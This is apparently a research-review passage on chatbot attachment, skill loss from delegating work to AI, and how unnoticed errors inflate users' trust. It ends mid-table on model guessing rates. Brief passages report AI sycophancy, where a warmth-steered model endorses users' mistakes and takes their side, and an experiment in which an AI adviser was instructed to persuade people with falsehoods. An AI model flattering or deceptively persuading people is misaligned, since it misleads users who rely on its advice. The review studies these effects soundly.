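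Grief over losing a chatbot is much stronger evidence of attachment than a questionnaire score about a hypothetical loss. Grief alone does not establish dependence, which would require lasting difficulty coping without the chatbot. People also grieve for a cancelled television series or a closed café and then move on. The reactions to the withdrawal of GPT-4o show that a company can cause real distress with an ordinary product decision, and that a small group of attached users can make it reverse such a decision for a time.

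### How attachment can become trust

Attachment could affect a person's judgement of a chatbot in several ways. The bookkeeper may feel that it understands her and conclude that its advice about her sister must be well informed. She may be reluctant to look for faults in something she is fond of. A warm chatbot may also agree with her more, so she has fewer occasions to doubt it.

Kirk's trial offers some evidence for the first step. Participants who used warmer versions of the model scored slightly higher, by 2.7 points, on a measure that combined acting on the AI's advice or information with wanting to consult it about problems between sessions. However, they did not rate it as more helpful.

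Personal topics had a larger effect on this measure, and the difference from policy debates grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. That growth could reflect deepening trust, or it could mean that talking about one's own life produces more advice to act on than debating policy does.

Warmth also changed people's beliefs about the AI. On a scale from tool to friend, the warmer versions moved participants 14 points towards friend, although on average they still placed the AI nearer to tool. Participants' belief that AI seems conscious rose by 11 points, and their belief that it actually is conscious rose by five. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a friend with feelings may judge its advice by how loyal it seems, which doesn't show whether the advice is right.

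The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a wider range than participants experienced. Kirk's team therefore cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. The finding also suggests that the versions people grew attached to were more likely to endorse their mistakes. In Vecchione's interviews, people described this kind of validation, in which the chatbot took only their side of a story.

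In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who trusted ChatGPT more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Fang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They measured trust only once, after the four weeks, so it is unclear whether trust led to dependence, dependence led to trust, or a good experience led to both.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of deference in 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that consisted only of role-play. They define "emotional overreliance" as support-seeking that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, including handing important judgements to the AI. At least one related behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Twelve histories (10.5%) contained evidence of harm. Some users expressed less confidence in their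 own judgement.

These transcripts show people deferring to companions, which a survey about trust cannot show. They are less informative about how deference develops, because half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. The donors were also volunteers, and people who share their companion conversations may differ from those who refuse.

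Attached users' higher trust may also be justified if the chatbot gives sound advice. The two large trials measured what people felt and did, but did not check whether the advice was good. To test for misplaced trust, researchers would need to plant errors in the advice and see whether attached users catch fewer of them than other users do. They could create the two groups with a steering vector, if they found a way to make the model warmer without also making it more agreeable.

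## How handing work to AI can become hard to reverse

People can become dependent on a chatbot without feeling any attachment to it. A bookkeeper who lets a chatbot sort her expenses gets less practice. The next difficult expense takes her longer, so the chatbot looks like the better choice again. Each decision to use it can be sensible, but together they can leave her unable to do work that she would have done better than the chatbot if she had kept practicing.

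*The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop mathematically. Its numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but they let readers follow the loop step by step and see when it can still be stopped.

### The loop as two equations

The model describes one person who repeats the same kind of task. Her skill, $\theta$, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the level she would fall to without any practice. Her delegation level, $p$, is the share of the tasks she hands to an AI with a fixed skill, $\theta_a$. The error in a piece of work is the square of the difference between 1 and the skill of whoever does it, person or AI. A person with a skill of 0.4 therefore makes an error of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and an AI with a skill of 0.5 makes an error of 0.25.

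Her skill changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big]$$

and her delegation level changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,(E - E_a)$$

where $E$ is the error she makes working alone and $E_a$ is the AI's error. In the skill equation, $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ is the gain from practice, which is large when she does most tasks herself and still has a lot to learn. The loss from disuse is $\Delta p\theta$. It grows with the share of tasks she delegates and with the skill she has to lose, and $\Delta$ sets how fast unused skill decays.

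In the delegation equation, she delegates more when her error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller. The number $\kappa$ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ slow changes in $\theta$ and $p$ near 0 and 1, so both stay within that range.

### One learner, two possible futures

In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, the AI has a skill of 0.5, $\Delta$ is 2 and $\kappa$ is 3. Suppose the bookkeeper starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks. Her gain from practice is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ and her loss from disuse is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so her skill rises. Her error is larger than the AI's, so her delegation rises too. At this stage she would have no reason to worry, because she is getting better at the job and the AI is already reducing the errors in her work.

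But her delegation rises faster than her skill. When delegation reaches about 0.40, her skill has risen only to about 0.43, and she now loses as much skill from disuse as she gains from practice. Her skill then starts to fall, which widens the AI's advantage and leads her to delegate still more. She ends with a skill of 0 and a delegation level of 1.

If she had started by delegating 20% of her tasks instead of 30%, her skill would have passed the AI's when she was delegating about 25% of them. She would then have delegated less each month and ended up fully skilled and delegating nothing.

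These are the only two stable outcomes. The model also has a saddle point between them, at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third, where even the smallest disturbance can upset the balance. A curve through the saddle point separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. By the paper's approximation, the curve passes through a delegation level of about 0.24 for someone with a skill of 0.4, which is why starting at 0.2 and starting at 0.3 lead to different outcomes. This is called path dependence, meaning that where she ends up depends on where she started, as well as on how good she and the AI could become.

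The curve also shows why the process is hard to reverse. At a skill of 0.4, the bookkeeper is safe if she delegates less than about 24% of her work. Once her skill has dropped to 0.2, she has to delegate less than about 7%. So the longer she waits, the more work she has to take back, with less skill to do it.

She gets trapped because she adjusts her delegation to whoever is doing better at the moment, which a careful person might think is the right thing to do. Skill decay alone would not trap her. If she kept her delegation fixed at 0.3, her skill would settle at about 0.54, slightly above the AI's.

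With the AI, the bookkeeper's average error starts at 0.33, compared with 0.36 without it. When an identical bookkeeper working without AI reaches a skill of 0.5, the one using AI has reached 0.42, and the unaided bookkeeper's work is already better. In the long run, the AI user's error settles at 0.25, the same as the AI's, while the unaided bookkeeper's approaches zero. The AI user's work has still improved since she began, so neither she nor her employer would notice a problem unless they compared her with someone who had kept practising.

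### Why better AI widens the trap

The bookkeeper keeps delegating more until her skill overtakes the AI's, which takes longer when the AI is stronger. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill lowers the whole dividing curve. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the saddle to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of 0.11. The curve is lower still for people with less skill, so the bookkeeper who delegated 0.2 of her work and kept her skill with the weaker AI loses it with the stronger one.

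The warning signs also come later. In the paper's example, AI-assisted work beats unaided work for about 1.5 units of model time, but this period jumps to about 4 units once the AI's skill reaches roughly 0.78. A one-term course or a six-month pilot could end within that period and look like a complete success.

Better AI makes the loss of skill more likely but less damaging to performance, at least while the AI is available. Someone who depends entirely on an AI with a skill of 0.8 makes an error of 0.04, compared with 0.25 with the weaker AI.

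The model's main weakness is its assumption that a person who practises will eventually perform perfectly and beat any AI. That is reasonable for a bookkeeper who knows her clients, but less so for tasks at which AI already outperforms experts. The model also treats each task as either done alone or handed over entirely, whereas many people edit an AI's draft or check its answer. Huang and Vishnoi tried versions with random noise, two separate skills and an AI whose results depend on the user's ability, and still found two outcomes. They explain how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, but their worked example uses invented data.

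### What a company's incentives could shift

The equations do not include a company. The bookkeeper judges the AI correctly, and her skill and her delegation both respond to the same measure of error. Huang and Vishnoi conclude that this kind of skill loss can happen without a misaligned incentive, so a charity that gave away an honest, ad-free chatbot could also cause it.

Incentives can still determine which side of the curve people start on. Companies' default settings and prominent AI buttons affect how much work people initially delegate, as do employers' rules about AI use. In the default case, having a new user delegate 30% of their work instead of 20% is enough to change the outcome.

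Companies also influence how good people think the AI is. Suppose the bookkeeper delegates 0.2 of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5, but advertising and the AI's confident prose persuade her that its skill is 0.7. She behaves as though she had the better AI, so the saddle moves to a delegation level of 0.18. This puts her on the side of the curve that leads to full delegation, and she ends up relying entirely on an AI that is worse than she believes. Her overtrust causes her dependence, which is the reverse of the order critics usually describe.

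Making delegation quicker and easier would probably raise $\kappa$, the speed at which people adjust how much they delegate. Faster adjustment hurts people who are less skilled than the AI, because they hand over work before they have had time to improve, but it helps people who are more skilled, because they take work back sooner.

A company can also choose whether its product teaches users. In one extension of the model, people learn from the AI's work at a rate $\beta$, and those who delegate everything end with a skill of $\beta\theta_a/(\beta+\Delta)$, where $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill and $\Delta$ is the rate at which people's skill decays. If learning and decay are equally fast and the AI's skill is 0.5, they end with a skill of 0.25 instead of 0. A chatbot that explains its tax categories could raise $\beta$ if the user reads the explanation.

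AI companies may have little commercial reason to protect users' skills. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that tools which make people stop and think take time, so a workplace that measures speed will tend to buy a rival's tool without the delay. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, see no apparent economic reason for AI companies to encourage people to use their products less. They also searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of which concerned deskilling. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, but the result suggests that any developers who wanted to protect users' skills have had little research to draw on.

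### When a whole profession adopts AI

The bookkeeper also watches what other bookkeepers do. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. The results of working alone are proportional to a person's skill, which rises with practice. The skill of people who use AI drifts down towards a floor, $\eta$. From time to time, each person compares their results with those of a randomly chosen person and tends to copy them if they are doing better. Someone may therefore take up AI because it works for a colleague, or give it up to imitate an expert whose skill they don't have.

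AI-assisted work has a drawback in this model. The more people use AI, the more their work looks alike, and the less each piece is worth wherever originality counts. Frigerio and colleagues call this crowding. Whether adoption feeds on itself depends on

$$\Gamma = b_h(1-\eta) - c$$

where $b_h$ is the value of fully skilled unaided work and $c$ is the strength of crowding. The first term measures how much people lose by working alone once their skill has eroded, which pushes them towards AI. Crowding pushes them away from it. If $\Gamma$ is clearly positive, the population has two stable states, one with little AI use and high average skill and another with widespread use and low average skill. If crowding is stronger, some people use AI and others don't, and the population settles at a single mixture.

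In a simplified version with $b_h = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $c = 0.25$, a population that starts with little AI use stays there until the basic benefit of AI reaches about 0.93. Then nearly everyone switches. They switch back only if the benefit drops to about 0.33, because after the switch most people lose the skill that made working alone worthwhile.

The lock-in weakens when Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill separately. People who keep working alone stay skilled however many others take up AI, so the alternative to AI remains attractive for longer. If unused skill fades about as fast as people reconsider how they work, the range in which both states are stable shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. This would be roughly the case if, for example, skill halved after two months without use and people typically kept their choice for three.

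That protection has a drawback, because it works by dividing people into experts and dependents. When people stick with their choice long enough, the model produces many people near full skill, many near the minimum, and few in between. A population in which everyone is mediocre can have the same average skill and level of AI use, so an employer or government that tracks only averages could not tell the two populations apart.

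When AI produces similar outputs, its work loses value as more people use it, which limits AI use. Making the work more varied weakens this limit and can make AI use harder to reverse. In one comparison, greater variety hardly changed the benefit at which people took up AI (0.96 to 0.95), but it lowered the benefit at which they gave it up from 0.79 to 0.65. Frigerio and colleagues don't recommend making AI's work less varied for this reason, since variety has its own value. The limit also applies mainly to work like fiction or advertising. Bookkeeping clients don't want originality, so bookkeepers could probably all use the same AI without making their work less valuable.

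### What happens when the AI is taken away

In both models, people who use AI miss out on practice and are then worse at working without it. Researchers have tested this assumption directly, mostly in short experiments.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 American adults 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The AI then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

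The size of that gap is doubtful. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants could pass with the AI's answers. In a second experiment, 667 people first took a short test without AI, and the researchers based exclusions on that test instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance. A third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People who had used AI got 76% right afterwards and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%.

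In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who didn't use the AI solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but people chose how to use the AI, so their motivation may explain the difference.

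The experiments are better evidence that AI can reduce effort and practice than that it destroys existing ability, because a session of about 13 minutes can't erase a skill people learned at school. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. The experiments did not test whether the effect lasted until the next day.

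*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The AI group did not finish the learning task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar comparison of 55 students and adds a test after 48 hours. Students with AI wrote much better code, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against 0.69. But they remembered less of it immediately afterwards, and the gap was just as wide two days later. When asked, 41% of the students with AI could not recall a line of their code, compared with 4% of those who had worked alone. Students who forget a program may still be able to write another, but they will probably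 find it harder to fix the first one if it breaks.

| Task and measure, without AI | After AI help | Without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment: problems solved | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment: problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| Reading: questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Programming: recall score after 48 hours | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The results for writing and study are more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. It also describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain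 remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when it was removed.

In another essay experiment, by Kosmyna and colleagues, people using AI had higher average accuracy in the first session, but people writing without it were ahead by the third. Huang and Vishnoi cite this as an example of the early gain and later loss they predict. The result closely matches their prediction, but Liu and colleagues count the experiment among those limited by small samples.

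Several findings fit the idea that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but participants chose for themselves whether to ask. According to de Jong, Riedl and Bogert followed chess players over a longer period and found that how players chose to use AI feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated. Two stable outcomes would produce differences like these, but so would ordinary differences between keen and reluctant learners.

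There is much less evidence on skills that people already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The models predict this kind of loss, but the researchers compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop. The same paper cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) that found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit after AI help.

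Most importantly, these experiments test only half of the loop. They show that AI help can leave people worse at working alone, but none followed people for months to see whether those who lost skill then delegated more. De Jong similarly criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions, most of which measures results within a single session. The two stable outcomes remain a well-reasoned prediction until a longer experiment tests them.

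### Tutors that add practice and tutors that replace it

AI tutors are a useful test because their makers intend them to build skill. Two randomised trials in school mathematics reached different results.

The better result came from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The researchers asked teachers in half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The feature leads students through a problem instead of simply answering it. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, averaged over every student in those classrooms whether or not they used the tutor. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) equates that to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress and notes that the strongest students gained most. Google was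 testing its own product, though it had registered its plan in advance.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI help with high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted help did better during practice, but later did worse on their own than students who had practised without AI. A tutor designed to support students' own work avoided most of this harm, though Liu and colleagues call the improvement only partial.

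Both trials fit the explanation that a tutor helps students when it adds to their practice and harms them when it replaces it. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into lessons and 69% of students engaged with it. In the other trial, students with unrestricted help may have used it to get through exercises they would otherwise have struggled with and learned from. But the two trials used different products with students of different ages, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

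The Sierra Leone result complicates the case against engagement incentives, because a tutor can only teach students who use it. A company that persuaded students to return to such a tutor every day might help them, provided they came back to practise. But the company could not tell from return visits alone whether they were practising.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Losing a skill to AI may not matter if the AI is always available and usually right. A bookkeeper adds up columns with a spreadsheet, and nobody minds that she would be slow with a pencil. Suppose a chatbot saves her 200 hours a year, and relearning the work it does would take her 60. Even if she had a one in ten chance each year of needing to relearn it, she would spend an average of six hours a year doing so, and letting the skill go would be worthwhile.

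The models partly support this objection. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, losing skill harms performance only because the AI remains worse than the person could have become. An AI with a skill of 0.9 makes an error of 0.01, which is too small to worry about for many tasks. If AI does a job better than any human could, giving up the skill doesn't lower the quality of the work. People will reasonably stop practising many things, and a measured decline in unaided skill doesn't prove harm by itself.

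Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are steps towards others. A calculator can handle fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. This argument is strong for schools and trainees, but weaker for a 50-year-old bookkeeper who already understands tax and only gets slower at it, unless her firm also stops training juniors, because then nobody replaces her when she retires.

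The AI also has to be reliable in the cases that matter. If the chatbot is right about ordinary expenses and wrong about rare ones, its average accuracy looks excellent, and the person best placed to catch the rare mistakes is someone who has kept the skill. The doctors in the bowel study would care very little about being slower without AI, but if they miss a growth on a day without it, the patient can die.

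Whether help is available when an AI fails depends partly on other people's skills. A bookkeeper whose chatbot fails can ask a colleague, but if a fault affects a service that the whole profession uses, there may be few colleagues left who can do the work. In this respect, the split between experts and dependents that Frigerio and colleagues warn about is better than uniform mediocrity with the same average skill, because it leaves some experts to ask.

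Handing work to a chatbot may stop being worthwhile if the terms change. A bookkeeper who can still do the work herself will drop the chatbot if it costs more than it saves her. If she has lost the skill and would need 60 hours to relearn it, she must count that time too, so the company can raise its price further before she leaves. Competition from a similar product would limit the increase if she could easily move her work to it.

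## Why experience alone often fails to correct trust in AI

The idea that people who trust a chatbot too much will learn from its mistakes goes back to 1980s research on simpler machines, according to *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Bonnie Muir described trust that grows in stages as a machine performs well and shrinks when it fails.

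To learn from experience how much to trust a machine, a person has to notice an error, notice it soon enough to remember what led to it, and blame the machine. If an automatic pump overfills a tank, the floor is wet within minutes and the cause is clear. Software developers often get similar feedback, because bad code tends to crash or fail a test. This may be one reason their trust in AI tools fell even as they used them more.

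The bookkeeper gets much less feedback. The tax office may query a wrong category a year later or never, and by then she may not remember whether she or the chatbot chose it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that an error accepted midway through a conversation is often hard to trace from the finished work. If she follows the chatbot's advice about her sister and the quarrel drags on, she will never find out whether different advice would have ended it.

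### Trust can rise while the AI keeps failing

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief as evidence comes in, shows how much unseen errors matter. Suppose the bookkeeper's trust in the chatbot is as strong as if she had already watched it succeed eight times and fail twice. She then gives it $n$ more tasks and counts $s$ of them as successes. Her new estimate of how often it is right is

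$$\text{trust} = \frac{8 + s}{10 + n}$$

Her trust starts at 8/10, or 80%. The chatbot then gets only 10 of the next 20 tasks right. If she sees every outcome, her trust falls to 18/30, or 60%. That is still too high, because her estimate includes her earlier good impression, but it is closer to the chatbot's 50% accuracy on the recent tasks.

Now suppose she notices only two of the ten errors. The other eight look like successes, so she counts 18 in total. Reasoning correctly from what she saw, she raises her trust to 26/30, or 87%, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

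| Errors she notices | Trust after 20 tasks | Trust after 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 51% |
| 4 in 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 in 10 | 87% | 90% |
| None | 93% | 99% |

More experience with a chatbot doesn't help correct a user's trust unless she notices enough of its errors. If the chatbot's error rate is $e$ and she notices a share $d$ of its errors, her trust approaches $1 - de$, however long she uses it. With $e$ at 50% and $d$ at 20%, that is 90%. Her trust would approach the same figure if the chatbot made errors in only 10% of its answers and she noticed all of them. If her trust starts at 80% and the error rate is 50%, she has to notice more than 40% of the errors before her trust falls at all.

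She could correct for this if she knew how many errors she misses, because she could then infer ten errors from the two she noticed. But she can learn that only by checking some answers against an outside source, such as the tax rules. If she looked up ten answers chosen at random, she would find about five mistakes and learn more than she would from 200 tasks of ordinary use.

She may also notice a wrong answer but blame herself for describing the expense badly. She then doesn't count it against the chatbot, and her trust ends up where it would have been if she had missed the error.

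### What people learned with and without the right answers

People don't keep exact counts, so the example needs testing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments close to this example. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard enough that students got about half right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text conversations, and could change their answer after each conversation.

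The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did.

| Experiment and participants | Told the right answers? | Switched: AI always right before | Switched: AI right half the time | Switched: AI always wrong before |
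|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: 420 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: 263 adults recruited online | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant was least sure about, so many would have been ready to switch anyway. The researchers put the chance rate at about 40%. Experiment 3 is the better test because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback and ended with the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows only the people who talked to the AI, about half of the 420, and the others received a one-line hint.

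With feedback, people in Experiment 3 relied on the previously accurate assistant about three times as often as on the inaccurate one. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce people's reliance on the inaccurate assistant. They relied on it slightly more than on the accurate one, 48% against 38%, though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Everyone in the 67% gave up a correct answer. Feedback had taught them which assistant was usually right. This protected them from a bad assistant but left them more exposed to a good one's rare mistakes. Similarly, a year of confirmed spreadsheet formulas could make the bookkeeper accept the one bad formula more readily.

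Reliance was also high from the start. In Experiment 4, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. Participants were not told which adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. After four accurate conversations, the AI's rate had risen only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that use alone builds trust. People seem to start with a good deal of trust and lose it if they learn of errors.

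Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed, because in most of those first conversations the AI was arguing for the truth, and that is easier than arguing for a falsehood. When they compared groups with the same mix of true and false claims, a good record raised reliance from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that confirmed successes may build some trust even if use alone doesn't.

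In the early conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback accepted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false, so they could evidently tell the difference to some extent. Surprisingly, they still relied on the inaccurate assistant as much in the last conversation as they had earlier. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, the Bayesian example is too optimistic, since it assumes that every error the bookkeeper notices lowers her trust.

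Low trust didn't always stop people from following the assistant either. In Experiment 1, people who had received feedback rated the inaccurate assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still followed its advice on the last question. They also thought its wrong answers were about equally likely to come from honest error or deliberate instruction, when the researchers had instructed it to argue for them. People could therefore mistake an assistant that steers shoppers towards a seller's products for one that is just bad at recommending things.

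The five conversations in Experiment 1 took place in one sitting and lasted little more than a minute on average. The AI had instructions to persuade as effectively as it could and permission to say false things. An ordinary assistant mostly argues for what its training makes it likely to say, and few assistants are wrong every time. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have cared less than someone preparing a client's taxes would. The result without feedback comes only from students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback.

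Trust may also develop differently over months. De Jong cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system more over time, even though they recognised its flaws. Their trust depended on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance. Five conversations are too few to rule out such slow growth.

### How dependence could remove the checks

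Dependence could lower the share of errors a person notices, which we have so far assumed is fixed. Suppose the chatbot gets a fifth of the bookkeeper's expenses wrong and at first she catches half of the mistakes, so it seems to be wrong 10% of the time. Two years later she catches one in five, so it seems to be wrong 4% of the time. To her, the error rate seems to have fallen by more than half, but the chatbot still gets a fifth of the expenses wrong.

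A user could catch fewer of an AI's errors over time because she has lost the skill to spot them, because she no longer does the work herself and so has nothing to compare the AI's output with, or because she has stopped asking other people. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Lost skill has the best support, though different studies support different parts of it. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people practice less as they delegate, and several experiments found that people did worse alone after AI help. Jones and colleagues combined all four of their experiments and found that when people were only 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. When people were 90% confident, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and correct were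 harder to mislead. A bookkeeper who still knows the right category therefore has some protection against being misled, which she would lose if she forgot it.

But people can't rely on confidence to protect them from mistakes, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert were no better at resisting the AI, though people who enjoyed effortful thinking were. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts.

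In one small study, people came to trust AI more while feeling less able to check its answers, which is a worrying combination. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times in about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. The share who felt able to check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. For complex problems, it rose from 65% to 73%, then fell to 59%.

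However, this evidence comes from three small surveys, with 21, 36 and 23 participants who were partly different people each time. The fall from 86% to 68% amounts to about four people. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the third, and that change alone could have lowered confidence. The researchers ran no significance tests.

They also did not measure whether anyone had become worse at checking. Participants solved the same four mathematical problems in every survey, and overall accuracy hardly changed, at 75%, 76% and 72%. On the hardest problem in the last survey, 94% of those who had used ChatGPT and were asked about their confidence thought their solution was correct, while about half of all answers were correct. These figures cover different groups, because the questionnaire asked about confidence only if people had used ChatGPT. The paper gives the accuracy on that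 problem as 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another, but the count of 11 correct answers out of 23 supports 47.8%.

A drop in confidence could be healthy, because someone who realises that she can't check an answer may be more careful with it than someone who wrongly thinks she can. A test with planted errors, given at the start and again months later, would show whether the drop is healthy.

The evidence on whether it helps people to answer on their own first is mixed. In the research de Jong reviews, asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's reduces overreliance within single sessions. People who already have an answer can notice when the AI's differs. But all the participants in Jones's experiments answered first, and without feedback they still couldn't tell a good assistant from a bad one, since a disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong.

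It is less clear whether long use makes people stop trying to work things out before they ask AI. Most of Hümmer's participants said they still thought about a hard problem before turning to ChatGPT, and the number who went to ChatGPT first rose only from one person in 21 to four in 23. The share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose more, from 52% at the start to 70% by the end. This may have caught mistakes if they were checking their own work, but if they were checking one AI answer by asking for another, the check was weaker than it looked, since a model can repeat its own mistake.

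The claim that people seek fewer second opinions has the weakest support. In Hümmer and colleagues' surveys, the share who asked other people for help rose from 71% to 94%, then fell to 78%, slightly higher than where it began. The question covered only whether people asked others at all, so someone who went from asking a colleague every day to asking once a month would have given the same answer both times.

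Some individual cases fit the claim. One American woman in Beacock and colleagues' study said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". But she had recently lost a parent and already felt estranged from friends and family, so the chatbot may have filled a gap it didn't create. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial also found no overall effect on people's relationships. Still, even if people get second opinions as often as before, those opinions can become less useful. If a bookkeeper checks a chatbot's answer with an accountant who asks the same chatbot, the second opinion isn't independent of the first.

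### How confident guesses hide errors

An AI can make its own failures visible by saying when it doesn't know something. If it guesses in the same confident prose it uses for everything else, users can't tell from the answer where its knowledge runs out. According to research cited by de Jong, people take hints of doubt seriously when they judge what somebody says, but language models tend not to express it.

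Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" counts how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

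Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a guessing rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but it used an older set of questions, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the newer ones.

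The rate leaves out every question a model gets right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that the model is wrong 59% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, then it gets about 12% of all questions wrong, or roughly 57% of those it fails to answer correctly. So even the most accurate model guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

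Two imaginary assistants can illustrate how this affects trust. Both know the answers to 70 of the bookkeeper's 100 questions. On the other 30, one guesses 4% of the time and the other 59%. When they don't guess, they say they don't know.

| | Cautious assistant | Guessing assistant |
|---|---|---|
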